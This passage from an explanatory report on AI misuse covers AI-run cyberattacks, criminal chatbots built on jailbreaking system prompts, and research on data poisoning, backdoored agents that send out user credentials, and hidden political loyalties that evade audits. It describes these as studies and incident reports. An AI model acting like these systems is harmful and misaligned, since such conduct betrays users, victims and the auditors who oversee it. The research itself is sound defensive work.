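Activity shifted slightly towards live operations over the year. Between the first and second halves, tool development fell by 12% and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files) by 8.6%. Searching a victim's network for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%. Some of these changes may reflect better detection by Anthropic.

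The number of techniques an account used, which security analysts have traditionally taken as a sign of how dangerous an attacker is, correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.27) with the risk score Anthropic gave the account. It accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The typical account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, which got the highest possible score, used 30, and several low-risk accounts used more than that. GTG-1002 stood out because its system chained the steps together, so that the result of one determined the next without a person typing each instruction.

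This conclusion is plausible but rests mainly on one case. ATT&CK has no category for chaining steps autonomously, so the study couldn't count how many of the other 831 accounts did this. The sample also includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic could describe in enough detail. The 6.5% figure covers only accounts that used Claude to move through a network, and others may have done so by hand, with ordinary software or with another company's model.

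In September 2026, by contrast, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out or directed most of the operations it described. The two findings are compatible because the September report covers a few notable cases and a later period. Most attackers may still have been using AI to write code while a small number used it to run whole campaigns.

### Google's reports over the same year

Google's investigators see different attackers than Anthropic's do. They study misuse of Gemini, Google's AI model, and break-ins that its Mandiant unit helps victims investigate. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic described GTG-1002, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave a much more restrained assessment. It reported that state-backed groups were using AI for research, scam messages and coding, but that Google had not seen any of them achieve "breakthrough capabilities".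 It also said that attackers were only beginning to show interest in agents.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals planned to use this one against many targets at once, but Google told the software's maker first and may have prevented the attack.

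Google was highly confident that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The code's textbook style, many explanatory notes and invented severity rating are good evidence that a model wrote it. The evidence that a model also found the flaw is more indirect. The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models detect more easily than conventional scanning tools do.

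The reports from the autumn describe attacks that AI largely ran. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a criminal in the September report used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and prepared instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass password theft in less than six hours.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains how the November report went further. Google's investigators found a system named exploit_agent that watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out what flaw each one fixed, then wrote an exploit and used it. Data the attackers had collected suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

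"Fully automated" describes the steps from finding a flaw to breaking in. A person still built exploit_agent and started it, and one of its files contained instructions on where to enter access keys. Even so, GTG-1002's operators had to approve each move from reconnaissance to attack, but a year later Google had found a system that made that move by itself.

Google's reports may have changed partly because its investigators looked in different places. But Google was the more cautious of the two companies in February, so its agreement by November is more convincing.

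### Which targets are worth attacking

According to Anthropic, autonomous AI makes an attack cheaper but leaves what the attacker can gain largely unchanged, so targets that weren't worth the effort become profitable.

If a criminal would make $5,000 from breaking into a small business, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attempt yields $100 on average. The criminal will ignore the business if an attempt costs $400 in skilled labour, but attacking becomes profitable if AI cuts the cost to $40.

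In general, an attempt pays when

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker gains from a success and *c* is the cost of an attempt. The least valuable target worth attacking is therefore *c*/*p*. With a 2% chance of success, that is $20,000 when an attempt costs $400 and $2,000 when it costs $40.

| Gain from a success | Average yield per attempt | Worth attacking at $400? | Worth attacking at $40? |
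|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20 | No | No |
| $5,000 | $100 | No | Yes |
| $15,000 | $300 | No | Yes |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The $50,000 target was already worth attacking, and a successful break-in does it no more damage than before. The new victims come from the middle two rows. If there are 10,000 businesses worth $5,000 each, criminals can attack all of them for $400,000, get into about 200 and take in $1 million. At the old price, the same campaign would have lost $3 million, so nobody would have run it. Each of the 9,800 failed attempts may also set off an alarm that somebody has to check.

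Cheap attacks lose their advantage if they are much less likely to succeed. If automation reduces the chance of success from 2% to 0.2%, the break-even threshold goes back up to $20,000, even at $40 an attempt. Claude's invented passwords would have lowered GTG-1002's chance of success somewhat.

Human review also sets a minimum cost for an attack. If an operator whose time is worth $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each attempt, each attempt costs $10 even if the AI is free. At a 2% success rate, a target must then be worth at least $500 to justify attacking it. A system like exploit_agent removes this minimum, which is probably what matters most about it to a small business.

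Attackers can also save work by reusing a method against many targets. A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report found a way into an AI company's systems and then tried it on roughly 30 others in about four days, with small changes for each. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it, but the later attempts must have taken far less work than the first.

Shared suppliers change the calculation differently, by raising the gain from one successful attack. If a supplier holds data from 200 customers, worth $5,000 per customer, a 2% chance of breaking in is worth $20,000. Such an attack would have been attractive long before AI. AI adds the labour to go through all 200 customers' data afterwards, which would take one person 200 working days at one customer a day.

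The assumption that gains stay the same is only roughly right. In the 2025 extortion case, Claude read victims' financial records to decide how much to demand. If that helps criminals get as much as each victim can pay, the damage per victim will rise too. Competition between attackers, however, could reduce their gains. Alongside exploit_agent, Google's investigators found a script that deleted access tools other hackers had left on the same websites, so more than one criminal had evidently already targeted some of them.

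### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic warns against ranking cyberattacks by how little humans did. Autonomy increases the speed and number of attacks, but how serious each one is depends mostly on whose systems the attacker enters and what is inside them. In several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a person directed every step.

Ranking attacks by autonomy can place a less serious attack above a more serious one. In the Russian espionage case, a person made each targeting decision, and the victims lost defence technology and the identity records of hundreds of thousands of people. The fully automated attack that Google described targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, which usually hold less sensitive material.

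The people in Anthropic's cases generally kept the decisions that mattered most to them: which targets to choose, what to do with the stolen data and whether the results were real. They may have done so because AI was bad at making those decisions, or because spies and extortionists have definite aims and want to control how the agents pursue them. Better models would remove the first reason but not necessarily the second.

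Autonomy can still greatly increase the total harm, because small losses add up. Victims may never learn that they were targeted by the same campaign, and each loss may be too small for the police to investigate.

### Finding, fixing and exploiting flaws

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them before anyone exploits them. Google has an agent called Big Sleep that looks for flaws and another, CodeMender, that repairs them. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from its investigation of GTG-1002. Whether this is enough depends partly on how quickly each side finds flaws and how long fixes take to reach the people who need them.

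Otto reports that Google recorded 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. August may have been an unusual month, and the counts include only attacks that somebody noticed. They also don't show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI.

One workflow run by the Chinese-speaking group with the undergraduates found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month, more than the 2025 monthly average of exploited zero-days that Google counted worldwide. The comparison overstates the group's output, because a possible flaw is not yet a working attack, but it shows how much a small team can now add to the supply of possible zero-days.

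A software fix protects only the people who install it, and it gives attackers a clue about what was wrong. exploit_agent took advantage of this. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits had appeared. Most didn't work and were probably written by AI, but defenders still had to find out which ones were real.

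Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program and install a fix at an even pace over the 30 days after its release. If a working exploit appears on day ten, about 667 of them are still exposed. If AI brings that forward to day one, about 967 are exposed, an increase of 45%. Having the exploit ready within an hour adds only about 32 more, because few organisations install the fix on the first day. Attackers who can write an exploit in a day therefore gain little more by working faster.

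By the same arithmetic, installing fixes moderately faster does little against an exploit that appears within a day. If the organisations install the fix twice as fast, over 15 days, 333 of them are still exposed when an exploit appears on day ten, instead of 667. If it appears on day one, about 933 are still exposed. Faster installation still leaves an attacker less time to reach them all, but protecting most of them from a one-day exploit requires installing fixes within hours.

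Automated attackers are easy to notice. Google's investigators found that these tools give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces, and the attacks in Anthropic's cases mostly relied on familiar openings such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. A large company with a security team can take advantage of this, but the businesses that low-cost attacks newly put at risk are often too small to have anyone watching for them.

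## Models built or altered to do harm

In nearly all the cases so far, the models worked much as their makers intended, and the attackers had to get a model to produce what they needed for each operation. Threat actors can also use malicious model design, which means building, training, altering or corrupting a model so that harm or hidden control is part of how it works.

One way to distinguish a model designed to do harm from a well-made model being misused is to ask what would happen if an honest person used it for an honest purpose. When a thief asks an ordinary coding assistant for help with a break-in, the danger disappears once an honest programmer uses the assistant instead. If somebody has trained the assistant to put security holes in the code it writes, the honest programmer gets the holes too. The test fails when somebody strips a model of its refusals in order to sell it to criminals,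 because the result can be harmless in honest hands. This still counts as malicious design, since the seller altered the model so that it could be used for harm.

The culprit may be the company that makes the model, someone who modifies it later, or an outsider who plants harmful text in its training data. The victims may be the model's users or other people.

| Who corrupts the model | Harm to third parties | Harm to the model's own users |
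|---|---|---|
| Maker | Trains a model to write scam messages for paying criminals | Trains a model to favour one politician in secret |
| Modifier | Strips out a model's refusals and sells the result to criminals | Alters an agent so that it also sends its user's passwords to a thief |
| Outsider | Plants data that makes a model help with harmful requests when a certain cue appears | Plants data that makes an agent run an attacker's commands on its user's computer |

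### One decision, repeated in every use

A scammer using an ordinary model has to keep asking it for new messages, but someone who corrupts a model only has to do so once, because its users then spread the harm. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) discusses a model that gives programmers code with security flaws. Each programmer could unknowingly pass a flaw on to thousands of customers.

Every copy of a corrupted model has the same fault, so the harms are also correlated. Suppose people use each of two models a million times. With the first, every use has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, so about 1,000 uses will go wrong, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. With the second, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody has corrupted the model, in which case every use goes wrong. The expected number of failures is again 1,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million.

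In general, if *N* uses each have a probability *p* of causing harm, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the number of harmful uses is

*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The last factor is the same one that made a thousand correlated voices equivalent to only about 20 independent ones. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the total typically is from its average. Here it is about 32 when *r* is 0 and about 31,600 when *r* is 1. An insurer could easily plan for the first model's failures, but the average is almost useless for planning for the second's.

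A real backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain cue is present, would fall somewhere between these extremes. But whoever controls the cue may be able to trigger many failures on the same day. Programmers also commonly ask a second copy of the same model to check its code, but correlation undermines this precaution because the second copy may miss the same errors.

Users of a corrupted model do not know that they are contributing to harm, so telling them to stop makes less sense than it did for Parfit's torturers, who each knew what the button did. Only someone who can inspect the model or its training data can prevent the harm. A provider that runs a corrupted model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

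### Criminal chatbots

WormGPT, the best-known chatbot for criminals, appeared in the summer of 2023. Its creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, built it on the open-source model GPT-J to get around the restrictions in mainstream tools, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*. After it shut down, other sellers took over the name.

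*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the underground market for "malicious LLM applications", or Mallas, in its first year. The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 commercial services. Adding 198 projects that anyone could use brought the total to 212 Mallas. The ones they could trace ran on eight underlying models. Some were uncensored open-weight models. Others were ordinary commercial models, most often OpenAI's, which the sellers had jailbroken with prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers obtained nine of the commercial services, and at least four of those ran on OpenAI's models.

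The services cost between $5 and $199, compared with $399 for malicious code from a traditional vendor. WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months. But when the researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT, they never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing. Some of WormGPT's revenue may have come from criminals who got nothing. Other services, such as DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, produced malicious code that ran and that antivirus scanners missed.

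In late 2024 and early 2025, two new chatbots under the WormGPT name appeared on a criminal forum. One ran on Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, said that the chatbots didn't exploit a vulnerability in either model, as The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* reports. The sellers had only written a system prompt, standing instructions hidden from the customer, telling the model to ignore its rules. A model that drops its refusals because of a system prompt has weak safeguards, even if that may not technically be a vulnerability.

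By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group considered the market mature. Sellers offered free versions with advertisements and charged more for features such as image generation, much as legitimate software companies do. They advertised nearly every notable tool as able to help with phishing.

Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described Xanthorox, whose sellers advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and scam messages. It actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Google could therefore disable the accounts behind it, which no provider could have done if Xanthorox had run on its sellers' own computers.

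New malicious AI tools kept appearing in 2026. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports on MessiahGPT, which the security company Trellix found. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that the security company Sophos found capable of generating malware. *Infosecurity Europe* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a surge in such tools on the dark web, citing Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon.

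There may be fewer new models than the growing list of names suggests. In December 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies warned that sellers were passing off ordinary language models as specialised hacking tools, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026). The buyers were mostly beginners, and ordinary subscriptions cost $20 to $50 a month. WormGPT cost €109 in 2023.

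Security companies sell protection against these tools, so they have some reason to make the market sound alarming. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) offer a more independent view in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that criminals had mostly adopted mainstream AI products, and that people had overstated the role of "Dark AI" in teaching hacking. Newcomers valued the company and status of a hacking community as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot doesn't provide company or status. These findings about the criminal underground may not apply to states or organised crime.

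Most of the criminal chatbots whose workings investigators have uncovered do not fit the definition of malicious model design well, because they are ordinary models with hostile system prompts. The models' providers can also cut off the seller's access. WormGPT, which used GPT-J, and Luciferus, which had no restrictions, come closer, but their sellers may only have picked models that someone else had left uncensored.

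### Models with their safeguards removed

Anyone who has an open-weight model's parameters can train it further, which can produce a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Some people publish such models. Lin and colleagues found that criminals had used one of them, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, to generate malicious code. The service FreedomGPT, whose published materials pointed to the same model, charged $10 for 100 messages.

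People also want uncensored models for innocent reasons. Novelists write about murder, security researchers need to study attacks, and many users are annoyed by refusals. Someone who publishes an uncensored model surely knows a few criminals will download it. If that counted as knowingly accepting the harm, almost any release of a powerful tool would be malicious. A better test is whether the publisher built or promoted the model for harmful use, or knew that this would be its main use. Advertising a model on a hacking forum as a malware writer is clearly malicious by this test, while a general release for hobbyists usually isn't.

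Removing refusals makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as writing malicious code, but no better at carrying them out. This probably explains why sellers kept returning to commercial models when uncensored ones were free. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, threat actors struggled to develop their own models and relied on mature ones such as Gemini. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that providers' safeguards had slowed the spread of new harms.

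That advantage lasts only while commercial models are clearly better at what criminals want. Simonovich told The Record that the number of uncensored models was growing, along with "entire ecosystems" of open-source models with tailored system prompts. Writing a phishing email doesn't require the best model, so for some crimes the advantage may already be gone.

### Backdoors

Removing a model's safeguards helps users who want to do harm, whereas a backdoor more often harms users with no such intent. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that had been altered to work normally until a hidden condition was met, and from then on to also send its user's credentials to somebody else. Anyone who tried the agent before then would have found nothing wrong with it.

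Whoever altered that agent had access to its parameters. Someone without that access may still be able to put harmful material into a model's training data, which is known as data poisoning. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would have needed more poisoned documents for a larger model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

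Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to poison a language model. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. They trained each configuration three times, which made 72 models in all.

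The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already means the text is visibly worse. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents had no reliable effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the effect.

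Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. This time the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when the cue was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker would find this harder in practice, because model makers choose fine-tuning data more carefully than they choose web pages.

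### What the gibberish test leaves open

Gibberish is a nuisance that users notice at once. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary that more harmful behaviour, such as writing flawed code, might not follow the same pattern, and that earlier researchers had found such behaviour harder to plant. The largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers didn't check whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that every commercial model goes through.

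Anthropic also pointed out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting the documents into the data that a maker actually uses, rather than the number of documents needed. The company called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the defender can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan. But the defender has to do this without knowing the cue, and has to find 250 documents among what would be about 155 million of the same length, or one in every 620,000.

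A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, partly answered the question about later training. They trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, poisoning only this stage, and then used several stages of clean training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived and made the agents run a command the attacker chose.

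When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 13.1%. These results are for the more effective of two kinds of cue; with the other, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Without a cue, the models almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a routine check of their abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

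The 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. But Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, and the largest model still sometimes ran the command at a share of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. A seriously harmful backdoor may thus need about as little poison as a harmless one, at least if the attacker tolerates frequent failures.

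Success rose with model size, which is worrying because commercial models are much larger. But results from three sizes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters are only weak evidence about larger models.

Other experiments had more reassuring results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and a later round of clean training on human preferences switched it off. Souly and colleagues had also found that further clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors. The experiments differ in when the poison was added, what it taught the model and what training followed, and any of these could explain the conflicting results. A maker can't safely assume that its normal training will clean up a poisoned model, though an attacker who plants text on the web also can't count on it still working a year and several training stages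 later.

### Hidden loyalties

A typical backdoor links a fixed cue to a fixed response. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studies a more flexible kind, in which a model secretly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. The model doesn't need a password-like phrase and can serve those interests in situations that nobody planned for.

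Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would help one politician, but only with users who already held certain extreme views. This loyalty showed up in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, and hardly ever in others. The researchers then audited the models by questioning them in various ways, without looking at their parameters or training data. The questioning never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best method worked only 17% of the time. Even with full information, the auditors faced false alarms, because the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers before the loyalty training.

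Checking the training data worked better. An AI model that read a sample of the training conversations could pick out the poisoned ones, though less precisely when they made up a small share of the total. A company that suspects an employee or contractor of tampering could use this method, but it doesn't help the public when the company itself is responsible, because the company controls access to the data.

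### Censorship by law and persuasion for a campaign

Some models slant their answers because a law requires it. Chinese rules, for example, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A refusal required by law isn't malicious in itself, and few people would object to a law against helping with nerve agents. Openness with the user matters more. If a model indicates that it can't discuss a massacre, the user knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. But if it presents the official version as settled history, somebody is controlling the user without their knowledge, which meets the definition of malicious design. This holds even if a government ordered the deception, although the order shifts much of the blame from the company to the government.

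The same model can mislead users in one country but not in another. Users in its home country may know that chatbots there follow the government's official position, but someone abroad who downloads the model, or uses an app built on it, may not.

A model that a political party tunes to win votes is harder to classify as malicious. It is designed to persuade, and any party could afford one, since small open-weight models can be trained to persuade about as well as much larger ones. But campaigning is legitimate, and a chatbot that names its sponsor and keeps to the truth does the work of a canvasser without tiring. It becomes malicious if it poses as a neutral adviser. The most persuasive systems in the experiments also made more false claims, so a party could end up with a deceptive chatbot without intending to. If its staff notice and keep using the chatbot, they have knowingly accepted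 the deception.

### Flooding the web to reach chatbots

A propagandist may hope to influence chatbots by publishing so much material that they pick it up. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, puts out millions of articles a year but has few human readers, so many observers suspect that its real target is chatbots.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 with false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). About 5% of answers from the four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. They concluded that the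 sites came up mainly for questions about subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. On this account, the problem is a gap in the available information rather than corruption of the models by the network.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard tested claims it already knew the network had pushed, and some of its prompts imitated a user looking for disinformation. This is a reasonable stress test, but it will produce a higher figure than typical questions would. The second study was small and covered fewer chatbots, so it doesn't rule out that flooding works on some of them.

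Neither figure shows how the false claims got into the answers. A chatbot with web search may find a Pravda page and repeat it even though nobody has altered the model. The maker can then rank or block sources, which can take effect the same day. If the model learned the claims in training, the maker has to filter the data and train again. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by asking the same questions with web search off.

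The poisoning experiments make the training route look more plausible, since a few hundred documents can be enough. But those documents taught models to react to a cue that appeared nowhere else in the data, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with a great many accurate articles. A false claim about an obscure subject would face much less competition, and Alyukov and colleagues also found the problem on such subjects. Obscure subjects may therefore be the propagandist's best opportunity, whether the chatbot learns the claim in training or finds it in a search.

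### Distillation and fraudulent resellers

A company can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to copy much of what the other model can do. Companies often distill their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run. Distilling a competitor's model usually violates the competitor's terms of service.

In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on a large scale. It gave totals for five of them.

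| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

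The totals alone are misleading because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The other two laboratories reportedly got their material through middlemen. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a market of resellers has grown up to provide access. They open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. Some also secretly save their customers' conversations and sell them to laboratories. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in stolen keys for AI services.

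Anthropic argues that distillation is dangerous as well as unfair, because its safeguards don't carry over to the copy. This is clearly true of filters, monitoring and account bans, which aren't part of the model. It is less clear for refusals, since a model that learns from Claude's answers could learn some of Claude's refusals too. A laboratory can also add its own safeguards, and the number of exchanges doesn't indicate whether it did. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that distilled models in its own research could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied conversations contained little on those subjects.

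The company has an obvious commercial interest, since it sells the abilities that it accuses competitors of copying and would benefit if customers or governments saw those competitors as thieves or as a danger. Its report gives only its own side, and here too outsiders can't see the account records. Google has much the same interest but makes a more modest claim. It calls distillation a form of intellectual property theft that poses a risk mainly to developers and hardly any to average users. It also blames researchers and private companies around the world rather than a few Chinese laboratories.

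Even if all of Anthropic's claims about copying are correct, distillation is malicious model design only if the laboratory wants the copy to do harm or accepts that it will. Zhipu's campaign comes closest to meeting this condition. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills, ran into the model's safeguards, and switched to two models that Zhipu's staff considered less well protected. But defenders need hacking skills too, so these actions don't establish what Zhipu wanted the copy for.

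The clearest deception in Anthropic's account involves the laboratories' own customers. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days and showed the answers to people who thought they were using its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some users of coding tools. Both saved conversations to train their models. One Kimi user, an engineer for a large Chinese state-owned company, exposed working passwords for the systems of several major companies. Another, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that their data had gone to an American company.

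## How much of the harm AI adds

A fraud gang that steals $500,000 with a chatbot's help might have stolen much of it without the chatbot. Uplift is the harm a threat actor does with AI minus the harm the same actor would have done with the best alternative available. Anthropic uses a looser definition, "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which doesn't specify what the actor would have used instead.

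How much harm a model adds depends heavily on what the attacker would have done without it. Suppose the gang steals its $500,000 in a year using a provider's best model. The table gives invented figures for what it would have stolen by other means.

| Best alternative | Theft with the alternative | Uplift from the provider's model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no search engine | $100,000 | $400,000 |
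| A search engine | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| A free open-weight model | $450,000 | $50,000 |

In a world that already has search engines, AI as a whole adds $250,000 of harm. The provider adds only $50,000 of that, because the gang could have downloaded a decent substitute. The substitute's maker can claim to add nothing, since without it the gang would have used the provider's model. Counted this way, the two companies together account for only $50,000. The other $200,000 would disappear only if the gang could get neither model. Each of Parfit's two gunmen could make the same excuse, since the other man's bullet would have killed the victim anyway.

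### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought this kind of comparison into the debate about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from misuse of these models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Because this is a risk to society, it depends on how well people can defend themselves as well as on what an attacker can do.

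The framework has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The analyst then establishes how much of the harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences work, before looking for evidence that open models add risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily defenders could adapt and to identify the assumptions and uncertainties behind the conclusion.

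Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six hadn't shown an increase in risk, but that doesn't mean the risks were low.

They also made two preliminary assessments. The first concerned sexual images of real people made without consent. This abuse was already common, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. They still judged the marginal risk considerable, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular person, non-experts could use the adapted models, and good defences were hard to find.

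In the second assessment, on automated searches for software flaws, the researchers found a low marginal risk. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

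That assessment dates from February 2024 and needs redoing. By 2026, the Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates had a workflow that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used Claude, a closed model, so its results are evidence of what AI adds to older tools but provide little evidence of what open-weight models add beyond closed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues didn't intend the framework to settle whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

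### Baselines that move

The comparison becomes misleading if the baseline rises with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of roughly 2023 technology with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the rising baseline, each new model can seem to add almost no risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10% over the previous one, the risk ends up about 2.6 times its starting level.

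Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if a rival offers the same abilities without them. Williams and colleagues argue that this holds for misuse only if threat actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

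If the gang in the fraud example doesn't know about the free model, its only alternative is a search engine, so the provider's model adds $250,000 to what it can steal instead of $50,000. If the gang could steal $600,000 by using the two models together, the provider's model would add $150,000 even for a gang that already had the free one. Some threat actors seem to combine models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a group of Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT for phishing and malware while looking into further automation with DeepSeek.

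A fixed baseline would show how much total risk has risen, but not how much harm a provider's next decision could prevent. Both figures are useful and should be given in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

### Speed, scale and depth

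To judge how much AI adds to an operation, Anthropic looks at the operation's speed, scale and depth. In its September 2026 cases, some attackers completed break-ins within two or three hours, and individual operators handled dozens of victims at the same time. Anthropic doesn't define depth precisely, but it seems to mean how far an attacker can get into a system and how much they can do there. The ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the AI to find the valuable data.

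These are good descriptions of what attackers did with AI, but measuring uplift also requires knowing what they would have done without it. Nobody watched the same people attempt the same break-ins unaided. Anthropic's view that such campaigns would once have needed whole teams is an expert judgement, probably a sound one, but not a measurement. Several attackers also used attack software that anyone can download and that they might have been able to run with another company's model, so Claude's own contribution could be much smaller than the contribution of AI in general.

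The Russian site DC Weekly is a rare case with data from before it began using AI. Wack and colleagues measured an increase in the number of articles it published, but the increase in harm may have been very different.

### Adding or multiplying

Guru and colleagues calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 for each of the 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. Up to 35 points are for threat, which covers the user's intentions, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for the model's contribution, meaning how far the model could enable the harm and through what kind of interface. The remaining points, up to 30, are for actual or potential impact.

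The score adds these three parts, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Suppose an account scores 0.9 for threat, 0.8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The product is zero. The plain average is

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.57

and with Anthropic's weights the account gets 59.5 points out of 100.

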